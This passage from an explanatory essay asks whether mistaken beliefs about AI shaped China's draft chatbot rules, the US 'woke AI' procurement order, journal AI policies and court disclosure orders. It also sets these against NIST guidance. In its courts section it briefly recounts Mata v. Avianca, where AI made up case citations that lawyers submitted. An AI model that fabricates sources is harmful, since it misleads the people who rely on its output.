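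In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules with similar aims for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to tell users they were talking to AI, prompt them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide.

Both measures address how people react to chatbots, without assuming that chatbots have feelings. A lonely teenager can become dependent on a chatbot whether or not it is conscious. The word "anthropomorphic" in the Chinese rules describes the service's design and does not show that the regulator thought AI was human.

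The assumption most open to doubt is that it helps to remind users that a chatbot isn't human. The reminder helps if they had forgotten, but people can know this and still feel that they are talking to a friend. For them, the break and the crisis procedure may matter more than the disclosure. A legislature that overestimated the effect of disclosure would misunderstand users rather than AI, and that could also distort a law. However, these two measures don't rely on disclosure alone.

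### Political neutrality in the "woke AI" order

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order directing federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in their output unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

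A model isn't neutral before post-training, so it could favor one party without anyone having intended it. One could read the order as an official version of the belief in a neutral core, which Lin calls a misconception. On this reading, a model starts out neutral, a developer adds politics to it, and the government need only insist that developers stop.

Correcting this assumption may not change the rule much, because the order requires neutrality in general as well as banning intentional bias. A buyer could apply the general requirement to a slant that came from pretraining. "Neutral" would then describe a target rather than a natural state, and agencies could try to measure how close a model comes. If the order banned only intentional bias, the correction would change the rule a good deal, because agencies would need to measure how models answer political questions, whatever the developer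 intended.

The order is also a procurement rule. Any large customer can specify what it wants to buy, and a government has good reason to avoid software that pushes its employees toward a political party's views. A critic can object that the order's own idea of neutrality is political, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. That objection doesn't depend on whether the officials involved understood post-training.

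The order's main example is an AI system that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its images. The example shows that the administration disliked such outputs and blamed them on the developer's choices, but not that anyone believed there was a neutral model underneath those choices. The order's text alone therefore doesn't establish that a mistaken picture of AI distorted it.

### Publishers' rules on AI

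The clearest documented examples of doubtful beliefs about AI in written rules come from scientific publishing. Lin examined the April 2026 policies of the publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA). These policies govern what authors, reviewers and editors may do, though they aren't laws, and they often include the reasons for their rules.

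| Policy wording | Lin's objection |
|---|---|
| Language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" (APS) | treats a model as a mere spinner of words and ignores tools and checking |
| Some models have training data only up to a certain date, so their knowledge may be incomplete (SAGE and APS) | ignores models that can look up current information |
| A model may reproduce large chunks of existing text (SAGE and APS) | suggests a lookup table and neglects uncredited paraphrase |
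| The organization running an AI will probably have access to what people enter (APA) | treats all products as if they stored and shared data in the same way |
| AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" (SAGE and APS) | builds a sweeping claim about minds into a rule |

Lin's objections are stronger for some of these statements than for others. A model can indeed write a plausible sentence that is bad science, *some* models do have old training data, and a model *may* reproduce text. Lin objects to what these warnings imply, but they are hedged, and remembering them could help a busy researcher. The claim about creative and critical thinking is not hedged. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the claim that they can't replicate human critical thinking is hard to defend unless it means only that they aren't human.

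Correcting even that claim might not change much. The policies call for authors to disclose their use of AI, verify citations and protect confidential material, and Lin agrees with these aims. An author should check a citation whether or not the software that supplied it can think critically.

Confidentiality rules are a better example of rules that would change. Suppose a journal forbids reviewers to enter a manuscript into any generative AI because the company running it could read the text. That makes sense for an ordinary chatbot account, but a reviewer who runs a model with published weights on their own offline computer sends the manuscript to nobody. A rule about where the text goes would allow this and could still forbid uploading the manuscript to an ordinary website. The journal might still prefer a simple ban because editors can't inspect reviewers' computers.

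Lin gives a similar example from the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted case citations that AI had made up. Some courts responded by ordering lawyers to disclose any use of AI, though the specific danger was citing a case that doesn't exist. A broad order would apply to a lawyer who used AI to fix commas but not to one who copied a false citation from an unreliable website. A duty to check every citation would address the problem directly. Here too, judges may have known this and wanted a warning that lawyers would notice.

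The publishers' policies come closest to meeting the test because some of the doubtful beliefs appear in their text as reasons. But Lin analyzed the wording, not how committees wrote it, so it remains an inference that those beliefs influenced the requirements. The policies may also have little practical effect. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. AI-assisted writing kept increasing, few authors disclosed it, and its rate did not differ detectably between journals with policies and those without.

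For contrast, Lin points to the Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. It distinguishes between pretrained models, adapted models and systems in use, and calls for organizations to document fine-tuning and connections to outside information and keep monitoring systems after release. Someone following it would ask whether a chatbot's false answer came from the model's weights, a bad source or a later change to the product, each of which has a different remedy.

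A rule that names today's components may need rewriting when developers build AI differently. Article 14 avoids this problem by requiring a halt in a safe state without specifying the method.
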